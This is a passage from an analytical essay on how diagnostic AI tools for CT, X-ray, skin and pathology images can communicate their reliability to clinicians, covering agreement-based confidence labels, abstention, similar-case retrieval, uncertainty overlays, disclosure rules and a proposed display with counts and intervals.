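Some designers replace the confidence percentage with a few categories. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system for monitoring commercial software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals usually can't inspect such software, so the Stanford system runs five other networks on the same scan and counts how many give the same result as the commercial software. It then shows the radiologist whether confidence in the software's output should be increased, similar or decreased.

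If the software reports a bleed, the label is "increased" when all five networks agree, "similar" when three or four agree, and "decreased" when two or fewer agree. If it reports no bleed, the label is "increased" when all five agree, "similar" when one to four agree, and "decreased" when none agree. Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans.

| Software's output | Networks that agree | Output right | Output wrong | Error rate |
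|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed | Fewer than five | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed | All five | 847 | 117 | 12% |
| No bleed | Fewer than five | 697 | 415 | 37% |

The preprint does not specify whether its "positive" and "negative" counts refer to the software's output or to the true diagnosis. In the table, they are assumed to refer to the output, because only that reading reproduces the accuracies the preprint gives for other bleeding rates.

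Agreement between the networks and the software clearly helps predict errors. Fang and colleagues emphasise that all five networks agreed with a wrong output in only 4% of scans. However, those 138 scans were 23% of the software's errors and 8.5% of the cases in which the radiologist would see "increased confidence". Most were missed bleeds. The scans typically showed very subtle bleeding or features that closely resembled it, so a radiologist might misread them too.

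The reliability of a category also depends on how common bleeds are among the patients. About 45% of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than in most hospital departments. If only 5% of patients have one and the networks behave as they did in the test, a unanimous "no bleed" is wrong about 0.9% of the time, compared with 12% in the test. The label is "increased confidence" in both cases, so a radiologist who moves between departments can't tell from it whether the output is 88% or 99% reliable.

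The preprint estimates how much the warnings could improve accuracy if radiologists corrected the errors among the flagged scans. At a bleeding rate of 5%, accuracy for reported bleeds would rise by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of scans. For outputs of "no bleed", accuracy would rise by 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4%. Overreliance or underreliance would reduce these gains.

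Stanford Medicine's summary, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, states that the system increased clinicians' confidence in more than half of the cases. In the preprint, that share is how often all five networks agreed, and the preprint includes no measurement of how clinicians reacted. The summary also states that clinicians can have high confidence if a majority of the networks agree, but the study required all five to agree. A hospital that trained its staff from the summary would teach them to trust too many outputs.

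### Twenty-seven errors under a reassuring label

A network can still make many errors in a region correctly labeled reliable. Suppose a map gives that label to 900 of 1,000 patients, and the network is right 97% of the time for them and 70% of the time for the other 100. It will make about 27 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, so nearly half of all errors will be in patients labeled reliable.

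It makes sense for a doctor to pay more attention to the smaller region, because one prediction in three is wrong there, compared with one in 33 in the larger region. But a doctor who shifts too much attention may miss more errors in the larger region. Suppose a doctor finds 60% of the errors in each region without the map, and with it finds 90% in the smaller region but only 30% in the larger one.

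| Region | Patients | Network's errors | Errors left without the map | Errors left with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accuracy | 900 | 27 | 10.8 | 18.9 |
| 70% accuracy | 100 | 30 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57 | 22.8 | 21.9 |

The map prevents about one error in 1,000 patients, even though its figures are exactly right. If the doctor found fewer than 27% of the errors in the larger region, the map would do more harm than good. These detection rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require a reader study.

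The totals also count all errors equally. If the 27 errors are mostly missed collapsed lungs and the 30 are mostly false alarms, the map could harm patients even though it reduces the number of errors.

### Leaving the diagnosis blank

A system can also abstain, as the prostate system did when it left 22% of biopsies to a pathologist. The doctor then sees no prediction for those cases and so can't rely on it too much. Abstaining would also address a radiologist's complaint in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

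*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* tested a simple rule on another detector of bleeding in the skull, treating any result with a confidence below 60% as suspicious. The AUROC was 79.7% for all scans and 86.5% for those above the threshold. Radiologists would have had to review 73 more scans, about 2.5% of the total. Some of the improvement is automatic, because removing the least certain cases makes the rest easier to rank. The number of missed bleeds fell from 19 to 16, so most were in scans the rule accepted.

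Abstaining therefore creates the same problem as a reassuring label, because a doctor who knows that the system withholds doubtful results may assume that it has checked the rest.

### Similar patients with known diagnoses

Another option is to show past images that lie close to the new one in feature space, along with their diagnoses. *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification* (Listone and Murano, 2025) proposes this for skin lesions that a model can't clearly classify as a mole or a melanoma. In its example, the model gives a lesion a 49.5% risk of melanoma, and the three most similar lesions in the archive are two moles and one melanoma.

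They checked the retrieval on 3,822 test images, 1,327 of them melanomas. On average, 72% of the five retrieved cases had the same diagnosis as the new lesion. When the new lesion was a melanoma, the share was only 44.7%, so the doctor would see about two melanomas and three moles beside it. Two melanomas out of five is a warning sign, because the figures imply that a mole has on average fewer than one melanoma among its five neighbours. A doctor who didn't know this might be wrongly reassured by the three moles.

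Listone and Murano also report that at least one of the five cases had the correct diagnosis for 93.9% of lesions, but five cases drawn at random from their archive, in which 26% of the lesions are melanomas, would achieve about 92%. The 44.7% is better evidence that the retrieval works, since random cases would give 26%. Doctors would use the system for borderline lesions, whose neighbours probably have more mixed diagnoses, and neither figure is specific to those lesions.

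Similar cases have two further limitations as a guide to reliability. If only five patients are shown and two have melanoma, the Wilson interval for the share of melanomas among such patients runs from 12% to 77%. The pictures also show what the similar patients had, but not whether the model diagnosed them correctly. A display could add the model's prediction to each picture, as long as the cases were held out from training.

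In the 2022 chest X-ray experiment, some physicians saw each suggestion with a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, and the others saw it with boxes around suspicious areas. When the suggestion was right, physicians were right 85% of the time with the typical X-ray and 93% with the boxes. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures were 26% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The typical X-ray always showed the suggested disease, so it could only support the suggestion. Cases retrieved from an archive can contradict the model, which may make them more useful for reducing overreliance.

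### Patient counts, overlays and maps

The phrase "based on 64 patients like you" would express an effective sample size in terms a patient can understand. However, a large count is easy to mistake for a sign of reliability, when it means only that the estimated risk is precise. "The network was right about 58 of 64 similar patients" is safer because it also gives the number of correct predictions.

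Overlays show confidence on the medical image itself. *Communicating Model Uncertainty Over Space*, a 2020 account from Google's PAIR group, which designs ways for people to work with AI, describes several overlay designs for a model that grades prostate tissue. The model divides a slide into thousands of small squares and gives each one probabilities for benign tissue and three grades of cancer. The designers tried paler colours for doubtful squares, smaller squares, and a tiny bar chart in each square.

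Pathologists found the paler colours easier to read than the smaller squares, and one called the bar charts "nauseating". They were especially interested in the model's second choice where it was uncertain. If that choice matched their own first impression, they trusted the model more on later slides. Their trust therefore depended partly on agreement, whether or not the model was right. They doubted they would use the overlays in daily work because the colours covered the tissue they had to examine. When the designers outlined uncertain regions instead, the pathologists weren't sure what to do with them.

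One design, which resembled a two-dimensional reliability map, showed circles in a separate panel and positioned each one by its mixture of probabilities. Pathologists kept asking why the circles in the lower left did not match the tissue in the lower left of the slide. A map of feature space could cause the same confusion because its directions have no anatomical meaning, and its distances may also be distorted. Google PAIR suggests that the panel might still help someone decide which slides to grade first.

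*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied software for judging how far a cancer has spread, and found that radiologists had similar trouble with an abstract display. In interviews, they most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, although it took more effort to read. The abstract display often undermined their trust, but some of that loss may have been justified, because their confidence also fell when the display revealed errors in the system's overall decisions.

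None of these studies measured accuracy with a map of feature space, so they don't show whether a map like UTMap's would improve diagnoses. The reactions to abstract layouts give some reason to expect difficulties. A hospital could avoid these difficulties by using the map only to calculate the patient's region and showing the doctor that region's figures instead of the map.

### What makers must tell users

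*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the main rules. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires makers to declare accuracy levels and metrics (Article 15) and to provide instructions that let the organisations using a system interpret its outputs properly (Article 13). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Kelly also describes the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans, in which a maker sets out how it will test later modifications to a device and what results would be acceptable. These plans mainly inform the regulator. As Kelly describes them, the EU and US provisions concern a system's performance in its intended population and include no accuracy figure for images like a particular patient's.

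### What an honest display would carry

A reliability display should give the number of labelled cases in the patient's region of feature space, the network's result on those cases, an interval for that result, and the hospital and dates the data came from. It should also distinguish regions where the network performs badly from regions where its performance is unknown. The following figures are invented.

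| State | Right predictions | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 291 of 300 | 97% (94% to 98%) |
| Inaccurate | 210 of 300 | 70% (65% to 75%) |
| Not enough data | 5 of 6 | No estimate, six labelled cases |

The second and third states call for different responses, and a single grey "low confidence" label would hide this difference. In the inaccurate region, the doctor has good reason to give the network's prediction less weight, and the hospital may want to switch the network off there. In the region without enough data, the doctor should read the image as if there were no prediction, while the hospital collects more diagnoses.

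The figures should also refer to the prediction on the screen. For an X-ray that the network labels "no pneumothorax", the display could show: "In this region, 6 of 240 patients with this result had a pneumothorax (1% to 5%)." A doctor is less likely to mistake this for the network's general accuracy or for the chance that the patient is healthy. It also shows the remaining errors, which might make the doctor less reassured than a figure like 97% would.

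The display needs counts and intervals for statistical reasons, and it needs to name the hospital and date because measured performance drops between hospitals. The wording, the three states, the date after which the display goes blank, and the idea that naming the remaining errors keeps doctors alert are proposals. Kelly suggests that hospitals check a system's performance and calibration every year and whenever the model or the patients change, which would be a reasonable schedule for updating the figures.

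Tests of these proposals need to separate the effect of the added information from that of a second look at the case. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine clinicians first diagnosed 100 skin images alone and, after a day's break, diagnosed them again with the six most similar labelled cases, so any change in accuracy combines both effects. One design in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which analyses 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, separates them better by having 33 radiologists read every case both with and without AI predictions, in separate sessions and in varying order.

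A trial of a reliability map would also need enough errors in the region the map marks as reliable. If the model is 97% accurate there, a doctor who reads 100 images from that region sees only about three errors. Researchers could add more wrong predictions, but then the 97% accuracy shown on the screen would be false during the trial, and doctors might learn to distrust it. If researchers keep the true error rate, they need more readings. Thirty doctors reading 100 images each would give about 90 chances to see whether a doctor catches a wrong prediction labeled as reliable.
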